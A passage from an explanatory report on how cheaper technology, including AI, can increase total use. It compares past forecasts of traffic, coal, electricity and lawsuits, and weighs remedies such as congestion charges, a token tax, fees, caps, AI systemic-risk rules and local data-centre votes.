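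*The Economist*, a Knowledge Problem blog post about the magazine's coverage of the research, reports that light consumption could rise tenfold within 20 years as LEDs spread. The magazine added that electricity use for lighting could more than double. The researchers presented this as a scenario based on past behaviour and were more cautious about what it meant. In Sandia National Laboratories' *LEDs promise brighter future, not necessarily greener*, Tsao said there was no reason to fear that people would be "perpetually bathed in light", because new lamps can put light only where and when people need it.

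So far the electricity forecast looks wrong for the United States. The Department of Energy estimated that American lighting's electricity use fell from about 700 TWh in 2010 to 641 TWh in 2015, even though the economy grew. Most American rooms were already bright enough that few people wanted three times as much light. The scenario runs to 2030, and demand may grow more in countries where many homes are still poorly lit.

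The forecast of more light has been more accurate outdoors. Kyba and colleagues (2023) estimated that the night sky became nearly 10% brighter each year between 2011 and 2022, based on more than 50,000 reports from volunteers who compared the stars they could see with star charts. Some of this increase may come from lamps that shine sideways and from LEDs, whose bluer light scatters more in the air. Outdoor lamps use only a small part of the electricity that goes into lighting, so cheap light can hide the stars even if it saves electricity overall.

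### The predicted boom in lawsuits

The law professor Yonathan Arbel, in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, predicted "an AI litigation boom" in "the coming years". The essay appeared in the University of Colorado Law Review in 2025, but Arbel had prepared a version for a judges' forum in 2024. He reasoned that most people with a legal problem never go to court, because they can't afford a lawyer or don't realise that they have a claim. A chatbot can help with both. When Arbel told one that his landlord wanted him to pay for removing mould, it replied that this was normally the landlord's responsibility. A tenant who had considered the mould bad luck might, after reading that answer, see it as a legal wrong.

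The boom Arbel forecast has arrived, at least in the federal courts, where self-represented cases rose by about half between 2023 and 2025, according to Shah and Levy's figures. About 4,000 of the extra cases were filed in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, while Arbel was still working on the essay, and the other 10,000 came later. He also expected AI to make filings longer, and the average case now involves more paperwork. Whether AI caused the boom is still disputed.

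Arbel was much vaguer about the size of the boom. He wrote that it would be at least as large as the gap in access to justice, but also that its size was "hard to gauge with any accuracy". By one of his estimates, 75 million legal problems a year go unresolved. The federal courts have gained about 14,000 self-represented cases a year, a tiny fraction of that, though state courts may have gained many more.

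He had no estimate of the elasticity, meaning how strongly the number of lawsuits responds to their cost, so the possible increase ranged widely. In a study he cites, a junior lawyer charged about $74 to review a contract, while GPT-4 cost 25 cents, roughly 300 times less. If the cost of bringing a lawsuit fell that far, an elasticity of 0.1 would mean 1.8 times as many lawsuits, and an elasticity of 0.5 would mean 17 times as many. The real cost has fallen much less, because suing still takes time and a federal court charges over $400 to file a case.

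Arbel also made the testable prediction that judges and legislators respond to floods of cases by making it harder to sue. For instance, after prisoners filed many more lawsuits in the early 1990s, Congress required them to go through the prison's own complaints procedure first. People who can finally afford to go to court may then have fewer rights to enforce. Some public services have already reacted to AI by making themselves harder to use, but there is no systematic evidence yet on how American courts are changing their rules.

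### How the forecasts compare

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ministry, 1968: large new roads attract 5–25% extra traffic | Right | About right | None given |
| British road appraisals, late 1970s to 1994: almost no induced traffic | Wrong | Too low | None given |
| Danish and British forecasts for roads not built, checked by Nicolaisen and Næss | Not reported | 7% too high on average | Checked in the forecast year |
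| British national forecast, 1989: traffic up 112% by 2025 | Right | Too high (it grew 44%) | Growth too fast |
| Jevons's projection, 1865: coal output grows 3.5% a year | Right until 1913 | Right for 1871, 14 times too high for 1961 | Missed the peak |
| Huber and Mills, 1999: digital economy uses half of US electricity within a decade | Right | Many times too high | Wrong |
| Tsao and colleagues' scenario, 2010: ten times as much light by 2030, and more electricity for lighting | Probably right for light, wrong so far for US electricity | Too high for US electricity | Not due until 2030 |
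| Arbel, 2024: AI brings a boom in lawsuits | Right | Too vague to judge | Right, but the rise had begun |

Only one forecast in the table, the ministry's advice of 1968, clearly got the size of the effect right. Engineers had counted traffic on roads already open and applied the results to similar roads in the near future. Measuring how people responded in the past seems to help, but Tsao and colleagues had a much longer record and still overestimated American demand for electricity. They took an elasticity from centuries when most people wanted more light and applied it to a country where most people had enough. Demand for cotton cloth changed in the same way in Bessen's data, so it is risky to assume that any elasticity stays constant.

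Satiation also helps explain the errors in British traffic forecasts. Goodwin reports that the distance each person travelled by car fell between 2002 and 2023. But satiation does not explain why coal output fell, since people wanted more energy than ever and got it from other fuels. It also did not limit demand for computing in the 2010s, when data centre use kept growing fast.

Data centres' electricity use stayed flat between 2010 and 2018 because efficiency gains almost exactly offset the growth in computing. Computing grew by about 26% a year, while the energy needed for each unit of work fell by about 20% a year. If computing had grown by 36% a year instead, electricity use would have nearly doubled. Forecasters therefore need to predict both rates accurately, because a moderate error in either greatly changes the result. Efficiency gains alone are a poor guide to total energy use.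 Steam engines became more efficient throughout the nineteenth century while coal output rose, and AI is now becoming more efficient much faster than data centres did in the 2010s, yet electricity use is growing.

Fixed capacity makes a forecast more useful, though no more accurate. When a road or a court is nearly full, any increase in demand makes people wait longer, so Arbel could give judges a useful warning without knowing how many lawsuits to expect. Power companies can add power stations, so they need to know how many to build. Huber and Mills forecast the direction correctly, but a company that had acted on their forecast would have built far too many. Even on a congested road, though, planners need to know the size of the effect to decide whether a new lane is worth its cost.

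These comparisons suggest explanations but can't confirm them, because the eight forecasts are not a random sample. People remember Huber and Mills because they were so wrong, and Arbel's prediction attracts attention because lawsuits did increase. Other writers may have predicted similar increases that never happened, in essays that are now forgotten. With so few cases, it is also easy to find a pattern that supports almost any explanation. A better test would collect every forecast about the effects of AI published in a given year, record what each one predicted, and check them all later.

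### Effects that people foresaw and ignored

Every forecast in the table is about an effect that somebody thought of, so the table can't show how often people miss an effect completely. It does include several cases where people knew about an effect and left it out.

Induced traffic is the clearest example of a second-order effect that was forecast correctly. Officials had described it in 1938 and measured it by 1968, and a 1971 textbook taught planners how to allow for it. The ministry already had this research, so better research would not have prevented the mistake. Næss, Nicolaisen and Strand (2012), in *Traffic Forecasts Ignoring Induced Demand*, write that transport models still often leave the effect out, although researchers have theorised about it for more than 60 years and now widely accept it. Goodwin reports that British models in 2026 still assume no induced traffic from vans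 and lorries, an assumption he considers untenable.

The 1989 forecasters could hardly have foreseen the decline in driving among young people, which only started in the early 1990s. The transport department's chief statistician identified the trend in 2005, and the department later produced a scenario in which it continues and new roads are worth much less. But Goodwin knows of no road project whose application for approval has used this scenario.

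Incentives may explain some of these omissions. Leaving out induced traffic made new roads look better to a ministry that wanted to build them, and exaggerating the internet's electricity use suited a coal-funded group. This doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest, but in both cases critics had published good reasons to doubt the numbers, and the people using those numbers had little to gain by listening.

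## What could limit the harm and who could act

Officials can respond to an effect they failed to forecast, but the right response depends on how the extra use does harm. If people's use harms others, a government can charge them for it. If they crowd something with limited capacity, whoever runs it can ration or expand it. If an alternative to AI is disappearing, somebody has to pay to keep it going. Hardly anyone has tested remedies for the effects of AI, although cities have tested charges on drivers for decades.

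### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

A charge makes people pay for the costs they impose on others. In the earlier example, a letter to an MP took ten minutes to write and 30 minutes to answer. If writers had to pay for those 30 minutes, someone who valued a reply at 25 minutes would not write, but someone who valued it at 90 still would. MPs don't charge for replies, so the best evidence on charges comes from roads.

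Since January 5, 2025, most drivers have paid $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day and $2.25 at night. According to MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the authority that runs the toll, 27 million (11%) fewer vehicles entered in the first year, and weekday speeds rose 4%. O'Shaughnessy supports the toll but reports in *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* that taxis and Ubers were barely faster than a year earlier.

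Both figures understate the effect, because speeds in the zone had been falling by about 5% a year. If that decline would otherwise have continued in 2025, speeds were about 9% above the trend using the MTA's figure and about 5% above it using O'Shaughnessy's.

Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, made this comparison more carefully, using Google Maps data and speeds in other large American cities to estimate how fast New York's traffic would have been without the toll. The toll made traffic in the zone 11% faster. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, probably because some drivers came back once they learned the streets were clearer. Fewer drivers return than on a widened road, where they can keep coming back until the gain is gone, because in New York each of them still has to pay. New highways likewise attracted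 less traffic in European cities with tolls.

Drivers who never entered the zone also benefited, because they share roads with people driving to it. Their trips became only 0.4% to 1.9% faster, but these and other untolled trips are so numerous that they account for most of the total gain to drivers. Cook and colleagues attribute this to how steeply delay rises on busy roads, where removing a few cars helps everyone else a great deal.

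The toll has done less for air quality. The MTA cited a Cornell study that found 22% less fine-particle pollution in the zone, but Cook and colleagues detected no effect. Warren (2026) reports in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* that New York's health department also found at most minor changes.

It is also unclear how well the faster traffic has lasted. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) shows that 3.4% fewer vehicles entered on weekdays between March and mid-September 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Yet the average speed of yellow taxis fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in the city's open records. Counts of entries don't show how far vehicles drive once inside. A delivery van pays once and can then take up road space all day, so O'Shaughnessy suggests charging such vans by the minute.

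Five years after London introduced its congestion charge, 21% fewer vehicles were entering the original zone, but congestion had returned to its level before the charge, according to TfL, the city's transport authority. TfL partly blamed a loss of road space. A charge can reduce demand for years without reducing delays if capacity shrinks at the same time.

Stockholm provides clearer evidence of cause and effect because the city introduced, removed and then reintroduced its congestion charge. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) describes a seven-month trial in 2006, when drivers paid about 1 to 2 euros each time they crossed the inner-city boundary. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and delays on main roads fell by a third in the morning peak and by half in the afternoon. When the trial ended, most of the traffic returned immediately. The charge came back in August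 2007, and in 2013 traffic was still 22% below its 2005 level, although the population had grown.

In 2016 Stockholm raised its peak congestion charge by 75%. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) found that drivers responded less strongly to the increase than they had to the original charge. The drivers who cared most about the price had probably already left the charged roads. People may also react more strongly when something stops being free than when its price rises. Company cars made up about a quarter of the traffic, and the number of them crossing the boundary rose by 4% after the increase. Their drivers had no reason to avoid the charge, because their employers paid it.

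### Taxing tokens

The nearest equivalent for AI would be a tax on tokens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge that governments would collect where the customer is, regardless of where the data centre is. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe 10 cents for every $1 it bills for tokens. The surcharge is mainly meant to replace the revenue that governments would lose if AI took over work that people now pay tax on. Irwin and colleagues would exempt smaller AI companies and businesses that use tokens to provide a service to other businesses.

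A tax designed to raise revenue is badly suited to making users pay for harm. If a constituent drafts a letter with one cent's worth of tokens, a 10% tax adds a tenth of a cent, while the reply still takes half an hour of a caseworker's time. Someone with a flat monthly subscription would not notice this, much as Swedish drivers of company cars don't notice the congestion charge.

The token tax fits electricity better, though still loosely, because electricity use rises with the number of tokens. Irwin and colleagues compare it with a tax on computation. If a developer finds a way to produce the same text with half the computation, the computation tax halves but the token tax stays the same. They count this as an advantage because the text still replaces the same amount of human work. It is a drawback for limiting pollution, since a company that halves its energy use pays no less. A tax on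 the electricity or its emissions would reward the saving directly.

A percentage tax also shrinks as tokens get cheaper. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold in a year, as Altman says it does, the falling price cancels out a 10% tax in about two weeks.

Enforcing the tax would depend first on cloud companies checking the number of tokens that AI companies report. If they could not verify the count, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model. Inspectors would examine the model itself only as a last resort. Irwin and colleagues say researchers have not yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages. A firm could also avoid the tax by running an open model on its own computers.

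The objection most relevant to rebound is that the tax would suppress useful demand. Cheaper AI spreads to more people and more tasks, and a tax that raises the price would prevent some of that growth. Irwin and colleagues reply that governments could wait until AI is producing transformative growth and tax only firms with profits above a threshold. They also argue that the economic dangers outweigh the benefit of lower prices, but they don't estimate the size of either.

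A rough calculation suggests that the loss depends heavily on the rate. Suppose customers spend $100 on tokens, the elasticity is 1.1 and AI companies pass on the whole tax:

| Tax rate | Fall in tokens used | Revenue | Benefit lost on unused tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $9 | $0.50 |
| 100% | 53% | $47 | $20 |

A small tax therefore destroys little value compared with the revenue it raises, but a tax ten times as high destroys about forty times as much value. The calculation covers only uses that people already want at today's prices, so it leaves out the loss that critics of the tax fear most, which is products that developers never build because tokens cost too much.

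### Fees, caps and more capacity

A court or public office can try to shorten its own queue without waiting for a tax on AI. The most direct way is to charge a fee, as American federal courts already do. A fee discourages people who expect to gain little, but it also discourages people with little money, however strong their case. An agency can exempt poorer people if it has staff to check who qualifies. It could also refund the fee when it upholds a complaint, which would deter weak complaints more than strong ones, though people would still need the money at the start. Stockholm's experience with congestion charging suggests that even a small fee might greatly reduce the number of complaints, but not that the complaints deterred would be the weak ones.

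A cap on how much each person may submit, such as STOC's limit of five papers per author, treats rich and poor alike. It works only if a few people cause much of the load. Suppose an agency receives one request each from 1,000 people and ten each from another 50, or 1,500 in total. A cap of two per person cuts the total to 1,100. If the 50 people's 500 requests came instead from 500 people who each wrote once, the cap would remove none. Most of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected involved ordinary people acting in good faith, so caps may often fail to address the cause.

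Adding capacity can shorten waits without turning anyone away. In the earlier queue example, an office that could handle 100 cases a month and received 95 took six days on average to complete each one. If it could handle 110, the average would fall to two days. But faster service may encourage more people to apply, and if the office then received 105 cases a month, the average would return to six days. The extra staff would still help, since ten more people would get an answer each month.

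AI tools can provide the extra capacity too, for example by summarising a 200-page complaint or finding duplicates. They are much cheaper than staff, and their capacity can grow as fast as the volume of complaints. But a summary may omit an unusual fact that matters, and people may learn to write for the software. If senders use AI to write at length and recipients use it to shorten what they receive, much of the computing achieves nothing. Caseworkers who read only summaries may also get worse at judging complaints for themselves.

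Each measure shuts out or burdens different people:

| Measure | Who loses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | People with little money | Someone else pays, or exemptions take staff time to check |
| Cap per person | People with many good submissions | People submit under other names |
| Word limit or template | People with complicated cases or poor reading skills | People split one case into several |
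| More staff | Taxpayers | Faster service attracts more cases |
| AI tools for staff | People whose cases the software misjudges | Writers adapt to the software |

### Keeping alternatives in use

A hospital could keep its doctors in practice by switching off its polyp-detection software for one examination in ten. If its doctors performed like the less experienced ones in the Norwegian trial, the hospital would find polyps in about three fewer patients in every 1,000. Patients whose polyps were missed might reasonably object, so doctors could practise on recorded examinations instead, if the skill carries over to real ones.

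There is hardly any evidence on how much practice people need to keep a skill. Researchers have mostly measured what people can do after they lose access to AI, which may show that a skill has declined but not what would have preserved it. The closest thing to a tested remedy is the AI tutor in the Turkish study, which gave hints and withheld answers. It left students no worse off, but the study covered only four sessions.

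Governments could fund alternatives that no single firm has reason to maintain. They could pay part of a beginner's wage or fund public archives of questions and answers, though money alone would not bring back the experts who used to answer on Stack Overflow.

New York does something like this for travel. Its toll raised more than $550 million after expenses in its first year, and the MTA is using the revenue to support $15 billion of improvements to public transport. In the example of the Downs–Thomson paradox, a better railway also shortened the journey for people who kept driving. A token tax could pay for trainee posts in the same way, but no one has tested whether such posts would preserve a profession's skills. The tax would also make the government more dependent on AI for revenue, which is part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

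### Who can see the total

An AI company can count only the letters its own model drafts, and it can't tell how many of those people send. An MP's office can count the letters it receives, but often can't tell which ones AI helped to write or whether other offices have the same problem. Following one user for months, to avoid what Li and colleagues call trajectory neglect, wouldn't reveal the total number of letters either.

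Cloud companies can see more computing use than a single AI developer can, because several developers may rent their computers. According to Irwin and colleagues, the largest cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether it is for training models or running them. These records could help a government estimate total computing use, but not trace where the output goes.

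Public bodies could publish how many requests they receive each month, how long the requests are and how long replies take. AI companies could publish rough counts of the complaints, legal filings and job applications that their models draft. A statistics office could then compare the two sets of figures without reading what anyone wrote. The comparison would show whether one overloaded public body was part of a national pattern, although it would not prove that AI caused a rise. Schmitz and colleagues had to assemble this information afterwards from separate reports.

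Even good traffic counts can leave room for argument. In New York, cameras record every vehicle that enters the toll zone, but SparkyData found that the available measures of speed conflict.

### What the law counts as systemic risk

AI companies have little reason to publish such figures unless a law requires it. The EU's AI Act seems the most promising place to look, because it imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, explain that such a risk must meet three conditions:

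- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

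The words "reach", "scale" and "society as a whole" seem to describe effects of volume. The first condition is harder to meet. Hacker and colleagues consider several readings of it and conclude that a risk probably qualifies only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in older ones.

On that reading, the flood of letters to MPs would probably not qualify, because a model several years old can write a good complaint. The flood of papers at STOC is more likely to qualify, because only very capable models can help people solve important open problems. Electricity use may also qualify. Hacker and colleagues argue that environmental harm counts because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy, especially when they reason at length.

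The code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply. It names four systemic risks that they must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Overloaded institutions are not on the list, though the code also tells developers to look for other risks, including risks to the environment and to society as a whole. It treats wide reach and compounding effects as features that contribute to a systemic risk, so volume can make a recognised risk more serious, but the code does not list volume as a risk of its own. Since each developer assesses its own models, no one has to add up the effects of all developers' models.

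The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however simple their technology. These services must assess their effects on areas including fundamental rights, elections and public health. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act, and they want the AI Act to drop its restriction to the most advanced models. But the Digital Services Act covers a chatbot only if it is part of a large platform or search engine.

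American state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act offer less, because they centre on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, and a queue that grows by a few letters a week doesn't fall into either category.

### Local votes on data centres

Some American voters have acted without waiting for a legal definition. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that voters sided against data centres in 40 of them.

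*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that voters banned construction or stopped planned projects everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, where the industry won. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Of those who voted, 77% rejected the developments, but this is not a national poll, and more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which people are most likely to organise where opposition is already strong.

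Unlike MPs' caseworkers, these voters could see the building that would affect them and had the power to refuse it. But a company that one town turns away can build in another, perhaps one with less political influence. Mahoney reports that data centres are already more likely to be in communities of color. Local bans may therefore move pollution without reducing it.

If enough places refused new data centers, total capacity would be limited. Unlike efficiency standards, such a limit can prevent a rebound in electricity use, because when the electricity supply is fixed, more efficient chips let people do more computing but can't increase the electricity used. But AI would become more expensive for everyone, including people whose use does no harm.

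State governments also have options short of a ban. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Texas Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres. Ruddock cites research that projects the exemption's cost at close to $3.3 billion. Ending it would remove a subsidy but still let companies build projects they thought were worth the full price. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for a moratorium until the legislature can pass restrictions.

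### The case for waiting

Every limit on use blocks something that somebody wanted, and the loss is hard to see. If a fee makes tenants give up justified complaints, nobody can count those tenants the way a caseworker can count the letters that arrive. In the earlier illustration of letters to MPs, faster writing was a large gain overall, even though the extra letters did slightly more harm than good. A rule that kept writing slow would have prevented that small harm, but the larger gain would have been lost too.

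The poor record of forecasts makes this argument stronger. If a legislature in 1999 had restricted the internet because Huber and Mills expected it to use half of the electricity grid, people would have lost its benefits to avoid a shortage that never came. Early limits are also likely to block uses that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody will defend those uses when the legislature votes.

How much value people lose to a limit depends partly on its form. A Stockholm driver who gave up a trip to avoid a charge of 2 euros can't have valued it at more than 2 euros above the next best option, or they would have paid. A charge therefore limits the loss on each use it prevents, at least for people who can afford to pay, while a ban can block a use worth thousands of euros.

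A temporary trial limits the damage if a policy turns out to be a mistake. Before Stockholm's trial of a congestion charge, 39% of newspaper articles about the charge were negative and 3% were positive. Afterwards, 22% were negative and 42% were positive, and 53% of voters chose to keep it. Eliasson reports that support later passed two thirds. Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in 2013, and Börjesson and Kristoffersson report that support there rose at first but then declined. A public body could test a fee or a cap this way by announcing an end date in advance and comparing who applies before, during and after the trial.

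Waiting is more dangerous if the harm would be hard to reverse. A court can clear a backlog by hiring staff, but a profession that has stopped training beginners may need decades to recover. In such cases, governments can begin with measures like paying for trainee posts or publishing counts of requests. These cost money, but they don't block any use of AI, so no one has to give up a benefit it already provides.
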